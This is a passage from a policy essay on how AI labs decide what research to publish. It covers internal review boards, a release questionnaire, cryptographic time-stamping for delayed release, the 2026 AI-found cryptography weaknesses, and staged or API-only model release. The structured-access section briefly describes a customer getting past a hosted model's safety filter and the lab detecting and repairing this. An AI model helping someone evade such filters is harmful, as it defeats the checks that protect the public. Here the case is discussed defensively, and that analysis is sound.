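| Two | 3% | 22% |
| Three | 0.1% | 66% |

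Requiring only one objection makes sense if a dangerous paper could do enormous harm, while requiring two makes sense if most papers are harmless and delay is a serious drawback. In practice the members would work for the same company and read the same draft, so they would make some of the same errors. Adding members would therefore help less than these figures indicate.

A review board can also have powers between advice and a veto. It could be allowed to delay a paper for a month but not to stop it. Or leaders could be free to overrule the board as long as they write down their reasons and send them to the company's directors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets up something similar for models. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of directors oversees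 the process.

Wasil and colleagues admit that reviewers could suffer for their advice. A member who knows that the leaders are excited about a paper may fear retaliation for recommending against it, and even a mistaken fear could influence the recommendation. In the example above, if fear raised each member's chance of staying silent about a dangerous paper from 30% to 50%, a board that needed two objections would let through half of the dangerous papers instead of 22%.

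Their main answer is that leaders should support the board "verbally and behaviorally". But reviewers would have reason to fear those same leaders. Anonymous votes would offer little protection on a board of three, where everyone can guess who is worried about what. It would help more if someone other than the lab's managers decided reviewers' pay and promotion, or if the board reported to the directors. In the 2023 survey of AI governance experts described below, 44 of 51 respondents agreed that labs should have an internal audit team with this kind of independence from senior management.

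### DeepMind's review committee

DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee existed before the proposal. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee that met every two weeks, with a rotating membership broader than the proposed board's. It included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff.

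The article's main example is AlphaFold. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts in biology, biosecurity, human rights and other fields, who persuaded the company that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins because so many practical barriers remained. Many of them also argued for free access. DeepMind had considered leaving out low-confidence predictions, but the experts explained why biologists needed them, along with a clear measure of each prediction's reliability. The committee then endorsed releases that included two papers in *Nature*, the code and a free database, which had grown to more than 200 million predicted structures by the time of the article.

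In this case, review led to a fuller and more useful release. That counts in the committee's favour, since a board that can only cut material from papers will soon lose most researchers' support. But the case doesn't show whether the committee could stop something the company wanted to do. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that members regularly suggested changing or slowing down work, but they give no example. They also don't report how many papers the committee saw, how many it turned down or whether managers ever overruled it.

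Google DeepMind later described a similar body, the Responsibility and Safety Council. *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from September 2024, says the council evaluates the company's research, projects and collaborations. It is unclear whether the council replaced the earlier committee, or what part it plays in the company's stricter vetting of papers. If one process handles both danger and commercial sensitivity, an author whose paper is rejected may never learn which was the reason.

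No leading lab appears to regularly publish how many papers its reviewers have changed or stopped. Such figures would reveal little to a rival. For example, a lab could report that in one year its board exempted 150 papers, reviewed 20, asked for changes to 6 and advised against publishing 2, and that the lab's leaders overruled the board once. Outsiders could then at least see whether the board ever disagreed with the company.

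### Support among researchers and experts

Two surveys found majority support for reviewing research before publication, but the majorities differed greatly in size. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 59% favoured review, with 20% agreeing strongly and 39% only somewhat, while 33% disagreed and 6% did not know. Only part of the sample was asked the question, and 373 people answered.

Zhang and colleagues defined the practice as a strong institutional norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing work that has some chance of doing harm. The lead and senior authors would take part in the discussion, which would last at least an hour and could lead to a decision such as leaving out part of the research. Respondents also had to consider how much of researchers' time this would take. Those who knew more about AI safety, or thought it deserved higher priority, were more likely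 to agree.

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to take a survey. Of the 51 who replied, 25 worked at labs. Fifty of the 51 (98%) agreed with the statement "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms", 38 of them strongly, and one strongly disagreed. The term "AGI labs" covered companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, along with others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta.

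The difference between 59% and 98% probably comes more from who was asked, and what they were asked, than from a change of opinion between 2019 and 2023. Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and such people were also more favourable in the earlier survey. The statement they used covered only a few powerful labs and left out what a review would cost or involve. They suspect that such abstract wording raised agreement throughout their survey, in which an average of 85% of respondents supported each of the 50 proposed practices.

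Neither survey shows support for the board that Wasil and colleagues describe. A respondent could agree with the 2023 statement while thinking only of a short conversation with a manager. Two respondents suggested internal review boards unprompted when Schuett and colleagues asked what was missing from their list. The 2019 result is more useful to a lab because it suggests that a third of researchers might resist even an hour's discussion. A board depends on researchers telling it what they are working on.

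Of the 38 respondents in 2023 who rated the idea, 33 also agreed that labs should publicly explain how they make high-stakes decisions about developing and deploying models. Schuett and colleagues observed that the existing statements covered only particular decisions or types of model.

### The ten questions

The board would base its discussion on the questionnaire that Wasil and colleagues put in their appendix. Its ten questions fall into four groups.

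| Group | Questions | What researchers have to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 and 2 | Possible misuse and how to reduce it; the effect on the risk of a catastrophe |
| Other developers and the public | 3 to 6 | Whether the work speeds up the race; whether it feeds hype; what would happen if every lab released such work; how much it helps incautious labs |
| Benefits and alternatives | 7 and 8 | What the lab hopes to gain by sharing, and whether it could gain this with a more limited release |
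| Checks | 9 and 10 | What outside experts think; whether colleagues have tried to find faults in the plan; anything else that is uncertain |

Two of the questions come with exercises. For question 2, researchers imagine that the release has led to a disaster and work out what might have happened. If any of their stories is at least somewhat plausible, they should look for another way to release the work. Wasil and colleagues suggest counting an incident as a catastrophe if it kills 1,000 people or costs $1 billion. For question 3, researchers imagine that a different group has released the work and that their own lab didn't already have it. If the release would help them build more powerful AI or make them hurry, it would probably do the same to their competitors.

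After the ten questions, the researchers propose what to release, to whom, when, how and why. They also explain how they will prevent leaks and monitor what happens after the release.

### A cheaper way to train models

In the earlier example, a lab can train a language model to the usual standard with a third of the usual computing power, cutting the cost of a training run from, say, $90 million to $30 million. The team has also noticed that models trained this way lose their safeguards more easily when fine-tuned. It wants to publish a paper with the full method and code, and the company plans to lower its prices the same week.

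The team first considers what harm its method could do. The method would save electricity and let more groups study large models, and a gang of swindlers would gain little from it directly, since they could not afford even $30 million. But the team can describe a plausible disaster. A developer with a budget of $40 million trains a model it could not afford before and releases the weights after hardly any testing. Criminals then remove the weakened safeguards and use the model to attack a payment network, causing losses of more than $1 billion. The team therefore has to consider other ways to release the work.

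The answers about other developers are more worrying. If a rival had published the method, the lab would have adopted it within weeks and used the savings to train a larger model, so it should expect its rivals to do the same. A headline announcing that AI had become three times cheaper would attract even more rivals. The governance team then imagines that every lab publishes its savings. If four labs each publish a method that cuts the computing power by a third, and the methods work together, a model will need only about a fifth of the original amount (2/3 to the fourth power). The team knows of eight developers that could afford the new price but not the old one, and considers three of them careless.

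The benefits of publishing come next. The authors want credit, and the company wants to attract good researchers. Outsiders benefit most from the warning about safeguards, because other labs may be cutting costs in ways that do the same damage. Someone studying the weakness needs models to test but doesn't need the recipe for training them. Officials who use computing power as a rough guide to how dangerous a model might be also need to know that the same amount can now train a more capable model.

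Finally, the team checks its plan. It removes the training settings from the paper and gives the draft to an engineer who has not worked on the project. She recovers most of the saving in two weeks, so leaving out the settings is not enough. Two outside experts, who have agreed to keep the work confidential, report that a rival may be close to the same discovery. Nobody yet knows whether the method works for the largest models.

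The board recommends against publishing the paper as it stands and proposes four separate releases.

| What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the saving, without the method | The government's AI testing institute, in confidence | This week |
| Two models, one trained each way, which users can fine-tune through an API | Four university groups | From next month, for six months |
| A paper on the weakened safeguards, without the method or the size of the saving | Everyone | In about eight months, once the four groups have checked the finding |
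| The method and the code | Nobody outside the lab | The board reconsiders after nine months, or as soon as another team publishes |

The board also asks the company to postpone its price cut, because the cut would reveal the discovery. The paper on safeguards will also give rivals a hint, but the board accepts this because other developers may be making the same mistake without knowing it.

The questionnaire helped the team separate the warning from the recipe, a distinction that a simple choice between publishing and withholding would have obscured. But it did not determine the decision, because Wasil and colleagues provide no scores or thresholds. Another board with the same answers could have published everything, arguing that a rival was about to do so anyway. They also include no question about what the lab will do with the time it gains, and only one that is mainly about the benefits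 of sharing.

A lab could also make much of this decision for selfish reasons, since keeping the method secret helps its business. The company gives something up with the price cut, the confidential briefing and the free access for universities, so its leaders would be most tempted to drop those parts, and an advisory board could only object.

### Evidence from surgical checklists

Wasil and colleagues support the questionnaire with evidence from aviation and health care, where checklists can help staff notice dangers and speak up. They cite reviews which found that checklists can reduce fatal complications, and add that a checklist works best in an organisation that already cares about safety. The results can vary widely, as two large studies of surgery show.

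*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals, in cities including Toronto, Delhi, Manila and London. Surgical teams stopped at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and whether the patient had received antibiotics. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before 101 hospitals in the province adopted checklists with the three months after.

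| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Statistically significant? | Yes, for both | No, for either |

The checklists may still have had some effect in Ontario, since the study's results for deaths are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise. But the Ontario study was almost 30 times as large as the one in the eight hospitals, and its results rule out a fall by nearly half like the one found there.

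Several differences could explain this. The eight hospitals had volunteered, local staff led the work and trained their colleagues, and some of the hospitals had far more deaths and complications to prevent. Neither study had a control group, so other improvements might account for part of the earlier success. Ontario's government required hospitals to report how often they used the checklist, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. But the surgeon Lucian Leape argued in an accompanying editorial that many teams had probably not really used it. The reports would not show this, because staff could tick the boxes without doing the checks.

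An AI lab that introduced the questionnaire because a regulator or the press expected it would be in a position more like Ontario's. The questionnaire is also less likely to succeed than a surgical checklist. Nobody can look up how far a paper will speed up the race to build powerful AI, the way a nurse can check whether a patient has had antibiotics. Wasil and colleagues themselves warn that researchers may fill in the form as a formality or use it to justify a decision already made. Hospitals also learn within weeks whether a patient has survived, but a lab that makes ten major decisions a year, with effects spread over many years and many other companies, may never find out whether the questionnaire helped.

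### Impact statements at NeurIPS

The impact statements that NeurIPS required from authors in 2020 provide closer evidence, from AI research itself. Each had to cover good and bad consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Authors could write that the requirement did not apply to them, and 10% effectively did so. The share was 25% for papers on theory and 2% for papers on applications.

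The statements were more positive than negative. On average, each contained 4.6 words meaning something like "positive" and 3.6 meaning something like "negative". Words for strengths appeared about twice as often as words for limitations. Counting words is a crude way to measure frankness, since an author can use the word "negative" to deny any negative effects. Still, the result fits the Partnership on AI's warning about authors' incentives.

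Some authors took the task seriously. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. The paper still attracted imitators, which shows how little a statement can do by itself. A statement describes a risk to readers but, unlike the board's report, includes no recommendation about whether to publish.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The organisers of the 2021 conference said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist on responsible research, which includes a question about whether the paper discusses possible negative effects. Ashurst and colleagues concluded from the 2020 experiment that conferences should give authors better incentives and clearer guidance, and should be more open about the process and more willing to debate it. They also cautioned that a first attempt, with few examples for authors to follow, could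 not show what such statements might achieve.

The ethics review that NeurIPS introduced at the same time had more direct effects. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and that flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The advisers received 13 papers, of which the conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data. A small panel can therefore change what gets published, at least when it advises people who can reject a paper and do not profit from it. But these numbers don't show whether reviewers flagged the right papers, and *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that the conference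 released little information about rejections on ethical grounds.

The conference reviewed papers only after their authors had finished the research, and often after they had posted it online. Prunkl and colleagues contrast this with university boards that approve experiments on people before they begin. But those boards often disagree about similar studies, even though harm to a volunteer is much easier to define than harm to society. So two AI labs with equally conscientious boards could easily reach different conclusions about the same paper.

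Reviewers may also find that their field has no agreed standard to apply. In 2015 a computer-networking conference considered a study of internet censorship whose authors had used thousands of people's browsers, without asking them, to test access to websites. After long debate, the organisers published the paper with a note at the top about their ethical concerns. Such a note would not be enough for an AI lab's board if the method itself were dangerous, because a warning would not stop anyone from using it.

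Prunkl and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned the environment, and none discussed future effects on society. Some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who looked further ahead had brought specialists from other disciplines into their projects. AI researchers who fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risk on their own may do no better. A board drawn only from a lab's safety, governance and security teams might still need a biologist or an economist to explain what a paper makes possible.

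## Delaying publication until others find the same thing

In the example of the cheaper training method, the board agreed to reconsider its decision after nine months, or as soon as another team published the method. Wasil and colleagues call this kind of rule responsive release and would make it the default for dual-use findings.

### From discovery to publication

Under responsive release, a lab that discovers something potentially dangerous would proceed as follows:

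1. The researchers write a paper about it, as they normally would.
2. They add a short "security statement" explaining why they are not releasing the paper.
3. They time-stamp the paper, so that they can later prove when they had it, and store it in an encrypted private repository.
4. If another team publishes the same finding, or one that is similar enough, the lab publishes its own paper with the security statement.
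5. If nobody does so within a set time, the researchers may publish anyway.

Wasil and colleagues don't say how long the set time should be. They think the method suits information that would most help competitors or spread dangerous capabilities, such as a new model design or the Chinchilla result. Economists already use something similar. Before an experiment, they can register a time-stamped plan that stays private until they have finished the study and choose to release the plan.

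The main attraction of delaying is that researchers can keep a finding private without giving up all the credit for it. Wasil and colleagues also hope it will lead to useful debate about whether such findings should be published. If a lab responds to a rival's paper by showing that it made the same discovery a year earlier and withheld it for safety reasons, the rival may have to explain why it published.

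### Proving priority without revealing the finding

Scientists had this problem long before computers. The English scientist Robert Hooke discovered that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it. In 1676 he published this only as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he revealed that it stood for "ut tensio, sic vis", Latin for "as the extension, so the force". Wasil and colleagues use this example but give the sentence as "Ut Pondus sic Tensio". That can't be right, because the anagram has no p or d.

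An anagram is weak proof because anyone who guesses the sentence can check it against the letters, and the same letters may spell more than one sentence. When Galileo sent out an anagram about Saturn in 1610, Johannes Kepler rearranged it into a message about two moons of Mars. A dishonest scientist could therefore choose an anagram's meaning after someone else had made the discovery.

A cryptographic hash function avoids both problems if the lab uses it properly. It is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string. One common version, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits (ones and zeros), usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make two different files with the same string.

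To stamp a paper m, the lab chooses a long random string r, joins the two end to end and applies the hash function H:

c = H(r ‖ m)

The lab publishes c and keeps r and m private. When it releases the paper, it also reveals r. Anyone can then repeat the calculation, and if the result is c, the lab must have had exactly this paper when c appeared.

The random string r prevents guessing. Suppose the lab stamped only the sentence "Our method cuts the computing power by 33%". Without r, a rival who suspected this could hash the sentence with every whole percentage from 1 to 99 and find the match in less than a second. If r consists of 256 random bits, the rival would have about 10^77 possible strings to try with each sentence, too many for any computer. A whole paper is much harder to guess, but without r, a spy with a stolen draft could still hash it to confirm that it was genuine.

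The date has to be confirmed by a source other than the lab. The lab could print c in a newspaper or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, put it on a blockchain, a public record that is stored on many computers and very hard to change later.

Even a perfect time stamp proves only that the file existed by that date. The finding could be wrong, or the lab could have copied it from someone else. A lab could also stamp 50 papers with different guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out correct. A repository could prevent this by numbering each lab's deposits and making the lab open all of them eventually.

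It would also be sensible to put the security statement in the stamped file, so that the lab could not later invent a safety reason for something it had withheld to protect its business.

### When every lab waits

Responsive release depends on other teams publishing. If every lab adopts it, they all wait for each other until the time limit runs out.

Suppose a lab stores a finding with a two-year limit, and another team makes the same discovery every three months. Seven other teams will have it before the two years are up. If each has a 50% chance of publishing at once, the chance that the finding will still be secret when the limit expires is less than 1%. If each has a 10% chance, this rises to 48%. If all seven have adopted responsive release, it is 100%. The time limit therefore matters more as more labs adopt the proposal, but Wasil and colleagues leave it open. Even when the limit expires,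 the researchers may publish but don't have to, so the finding could stay secret indefinitely.

None of the eight teams would know about the others. Each might think it was two years ahead and either spend the time on careful safety work or hurry to use its advantage before anyone else caught up. A shared repository could help if its keeper told the labs when, say, three of them had deposited the same finding. The keeper could not tell this from the hashes alone, because two papers about the same discovery have different hashes. Somebody would have to read the papers, and the labs would have to trust that person with their most valuable ideas.

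If only some labs delay publication, they are likely to be the more cautious ones, which leaves the less cautious labs to decide when everything comes out.

Another team's publication also doesn't always justify releasing a full paper. If a rival posts a rough description of a cheaper training method and the lab responds with a careful paper containing all the settings, the lab may help imitators more than the rival did. The lab's paper would also confirm that the method works. A safer version of the rule would let the lab reveal its time stamp and discuss what is already public while withholding the remaining details.

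### Credit, similarity and safety research

Wasil and colleagues acknowledge three disadvantages of their proposal. One is that two papers published one after the other will probably share the citations and press coverage, even if one team can prove that it was a year ahead. For a young researcher, the wait to publish may matter more than the shared credit, because an employer can't judge the quality of her work from a hash on her CV. A lab could partly make up for this by counting stored papers when it decides on pay and promotion, though that won't help someone who wants to leave.

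Someone also has to judge whether another team's finding is similar enough. Suppose the lab's method saves a third of the computing power on large models, and a university publishes a related trick that saves a fifth on small ones. The university may have found the main idea, or it may have missed the part that matters. Wasil and colleagues would leave such cases to the scientists, their team or the lab's review board. All of them work for the lab, which profits if they decide that nobody has found the same thing, though the scientists may be eager to decide that someone has. The lab could reduce this problem by stating in the stamped file what would count as similar enough, for example any public method that achieves at least half the saving.

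The rule could also hold back research that makes AI safer. Wasil and colleagues propose an appeal process in which a team gets an exemption if it can show that the benefits of publishing outweigh the harm. If the lab has a review board, the board could decide the appeal.

This is a reasonable exception, but it puts the burden on the wrong people. The researchers have to argue for warning others, while nobody has to give further reasons for withholding the paper once it is in the repository. And if the same board recommended withholding it, an appeal may amount to asking the board to change its mind. For findings about dangers that already exist, a lab could reverse the default and publish unless the board gives a reason not to.

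### Comparison with a fixed embargo

A fixed embargo, such as Google DeepMind's six months for strategic papers, is much simpler. The table compares it with responsive release.

| Situation | Six-month embargo | Responsive release with a two-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Another team publishes after one month | The lab waits five more months | The lab publishes soon after the other team |
| Nobody else publishes | The lab publishes after six months | The lab may publish after two years |
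| Every lab follows the same rule | The first lab to make the discovery publishes six months later | The first lab may publish two years later |
| Judging what counts as similar | Unnecessary | Necessary |

A fixed embargo is easier for outsiders to check than a rule of waiting until others find the same thing, and it gives researchers a date they can plan around. But because the date is set in advance, the lab can end up staying quiet after another team has published the finding, or publishing before the danger has fallen. A lab could combine the two rules by setting a date for each paper, bringing it forward if another team publishes, and postponing it only if the review board gives a written reason and a new date.

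### The cryptography findings of 2026

Much of the encryption that protects payments and messages relies on mathematical problems that are too hard for computers to solve in practice. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems, which should stay hard even for future quantum computers. NIST, the American standards agency, has approved several post-quantum standards, but most organisations have not finished switching to them.

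In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude had found improved attacks on HAWK, a newer digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected any system in use. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Anthropic shared the research with the US government and industry partners before publishing it.

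Later findings were more serious. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered, independently of the other company, that part of the cryptography used to secure the internet is flawed. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods they affect. The companies said that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is also reassuring for time stamps, because one of those standards is built from hash functions.

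The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

Three days earlier, the NSA and two other agencies had said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither the agencies nor the companies named the affected algorithms in their statements.

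On November 30, Anthropic had also published four theoretical papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind several of the post-quantum standards, after showing the results to some outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. Their assessment, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that the main attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The cryptographers welcomed such research, with responsible disclosure, but expected others to improve the attack soon. According to the joint statement, the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to these papers.

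### What anonymous sources add

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, though VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them did. The companies have not said publicly how close they came to breaking encryption.

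*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to limit any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. In *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story in Geo News, two unnamed people said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research at the NSA's request, and one of them said that Anthropic had done so in October. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and a right to see significant findings first.

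The NSA has disputed part of this. In a statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026), the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was working with the labs to defend against foreign spies. It did not quite deny, in that statement, asking for a pause in one field.

The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* describes this as a restriction, not a shutdown, and notes that OpenAI had not confirmed the message. Chen's restriction reportedly covered lattice cryptography, a subject on which another lab was publishing.

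Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a podcast quoted by Geo News that the government had correctly decided it should determine "who sees what when" in this field.

### How far either model fits

Anthropic and OpenAI followed some of responsive release's recommendations by keeping dangerous findings private and eventually giving the public a reason. But the joint statement mentions no time stamp and no date or event that would lead them to publish their methods. It also omits when they made the discoveries, which is what a time stamp is meant to prove.

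The case is also close to the deadlock, because two labs had findings of the same general kind and neither published its methods. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same weaknesses. The government received both reports, so it was better placed to compare them, as the keeper of a shared repository would be.

In this case, the two labs were probably right to stay silent. Suppose a foreign team had published an attack in December. Under responsive release, the labs would have published any similar findings in response, giving attackers more to work with while most systems still used the old encryption. Defenders would have gained little from the extra papers, because the advice to switch to post-quantum cryptography would not have changed. For a weakness like this, a lab should wait until it is fixed before publishing, even if other teams publish first.

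Coordinated disclosure, the usual routine for software flaws, is a better match. The labs went to the government privately and agreed with it on what to say. However, a software company can usually finish a patch before the public hears about the flaw. Here the repair required a public warning, because a very large number of organisations have to replace their encryption. Foreign labs also learned from the warning that there was something to find, much as rivals learned from GPT-3 that a large language model was worth building.

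The repair will take much longer than the 45 or 90 days that security researchers usually allow. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had moved up their own switch, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Geo News mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap holds for cryptography, a Chinese lab could make the same discoveries by early March 2027, possibly before even Anthropic and OpenAI have finished switching.

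Switching to new encryption also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in the hope of reading it later. If the withheld methods could help them read it, publishing those methods in 2028 might expose medical records or diplomatic messages from 2026. Both models depend on the full papers eventually becoming harmless, and that may never happen.

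VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the labs' work. Wasil and colleagues expected a private repository to carry only marginal risks of leaks or espionage, which now looks optimistic.

### Problems that neither model foresaw

Both approaches were designed to control a document. Here, a lab can restrict access to the paper and still have an AI model that could repeat the discovery for anyone allowed to use it, so encrypting the paper would achieve little if the lab sold unrestricted use of the model. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI said they were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models as well as restricting access to the findings.

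Both models also begin after a discovery, whereas the NSA reportedly asked the labs to stop looking. A pause prevents new dangerous findings but also keeps the labs from learning how serious the problem is. The joint statement defends the research on the grounds that "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act". It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the anonymous reports are accurate, the companies had already paused the research when they defended it.

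The NSA has interests on both sides, because it protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. In the voluntary scheme of the 1980s, an author who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee made up mostly of outsiders. The reports about the new proposals mention no such appeal. One of the Reuters sources warned that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work, so that they could no longer see it.

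Saying only that a weakness exists also has drawbacks. The security expert Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that officials had named no algorithms and that the experts who knew more were, as he understood it, sworn to secrecy. He feared that organisations would panic, rush to switch encryption and take down important systems. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had been briefed, advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of web encryption were affected. But according to Faisal, two people told the *Financial Times* that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, a widely used version of one of those kinds.

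Naming the affected algorithms would show attackers where to look. However, the NSA had already issued guidance telling operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and outsiders were soon studying it for clues. A determined attacker could do the same, while a hospital with a small IT department would still not know which systems to replace first.

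## Releasing a model in stages or through controlled access

The cryptography findings led Anthropic and OpenAI to put new limits on their models as well as their papers. A lab has two main ways to let people use a powerful model without fully releasing it. Under staged release, the lab releases a weaker version first and stronger ones later, and watches for harm in between. Under structured access, people use the model through a service the lab controls and never receive the weights.

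Staged release spreads a model's release over time, and everyone eventually gets the full model unless something goes wrong. Structured access limits what users can do with the model, possibly permanently. A lab can combine the two, for example by opening a service to ten hospitals in March and to the public in June.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the values a model learns during training. Larger versions generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives OpenAI's own account of what it released and when.

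| Month in 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four outside groups early access to the larger versions of GPT-2, under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect text from fine-tuned versions. Cornell found that each increase in size added less to the model's ability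 to fool readers, which was a reason to worry less about the last and largest version.

OpenAI also looked for misuse. It sorted potential misusers into people with little skill, programmers who could build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. It monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they understood little about machine learning, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no working code for large-scale abuse and concluded that the less skilled groups were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It acknowledged that it could not observe the most skilled groups.

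How much a lab learns from seeing no misuse depends on how good its monitoring is. Suppose campaigns using a model start at random, one a month on average, and the lab detects one in ten. Over the three months between two releases, it would expect to detect 0.3 campaigns and would have a 74% chance (e^(−0.3)) of detecting none. If it detects half of all campaigns, that chance falls to 22%. Three months without detected misuse are therefore fairly reassuring about amateurs on public forums, but are almost no evidence about a foreign intelligence service, whose campaigns are harder to detect.

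Critics objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at NVIDIA, said there was no evidence that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI feared. An open letter in the online magazine *The Gradient* compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, arguing that society copes with faked pictures because everyone knows about the program.

The delay also looked futile once outsiders copied the model. In August, students at Brown University published their own version, which had cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, partly to show it was feasible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. This is a small example of the unilateralist's curse, because persuading Leahy did not stop the Brown students from publishing. By November, OpenAI accepted that motivated people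 could reproduce GPT-2 whether or not it released the last version.

The charge that the delay was a publicity stunt is harder to assess, since it concerns OpenAI's motives. But Solaiman and colleagues attribute forum discussions of misuse to press coverage of the launch. Much of that coverage was about OpenAI's refusal to release the model, so OpenAI's warning may have given some people the idea of misusing it.

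The delay probably did little to keep GPT-2 from anyone determined to get it. It did produce useful studies and data for detectors, with fairly little disadvantage to everyone else. Those benefits came mostly from the partnerships and the samples of text, which OpenAI could have offered even for a model it never intended to release.

### A service instead of a copy

OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane named and defended this practice. He argued that AI models are tools as well as information, so a lab can let people use a model without giving them a copy. In his view, the debate over publication had treated models only as information, which a lab either shares or keeps.

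Shevlane wrote that for controlled access to work, a lab has to restrict how people use the model and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. He thought both were easier if the model ran on computers the lab controlled than on users' own.

A lab that hosts a model and controls access to it can respond to misuse in ways that were not possible with downloaded copies of GPT-2. If a customer asks for help breaking into a water company's control system, the lab knows which account sent the request, and a filter can block the request or pass it to a weaker model that cannot do the job. The lab can also keep a record, notice that the same customer has sent 30 similar requests this week, and close the account. If the customer used a new trick to get past the filter, the lab can repair the filter for everybody that afternoon.

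Structured access through a service increases the number of people who could misuse a model, because easy-to-use tools let unskilled people do things that once took a programmer. Solaiman and colleagues raised this concern in 2019, when they feared that someone would build a public API for producing text in bulk. A service also gives the lab a way to catch people who misuse the model, but this outweighs the added risk only if the lab monitors use and acts on what it finds.

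In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, previously lead author of the GPT-2 report, argued that "open" and "closed" are the ends of a range and described six levels of release.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | DeepMind's Gopher |
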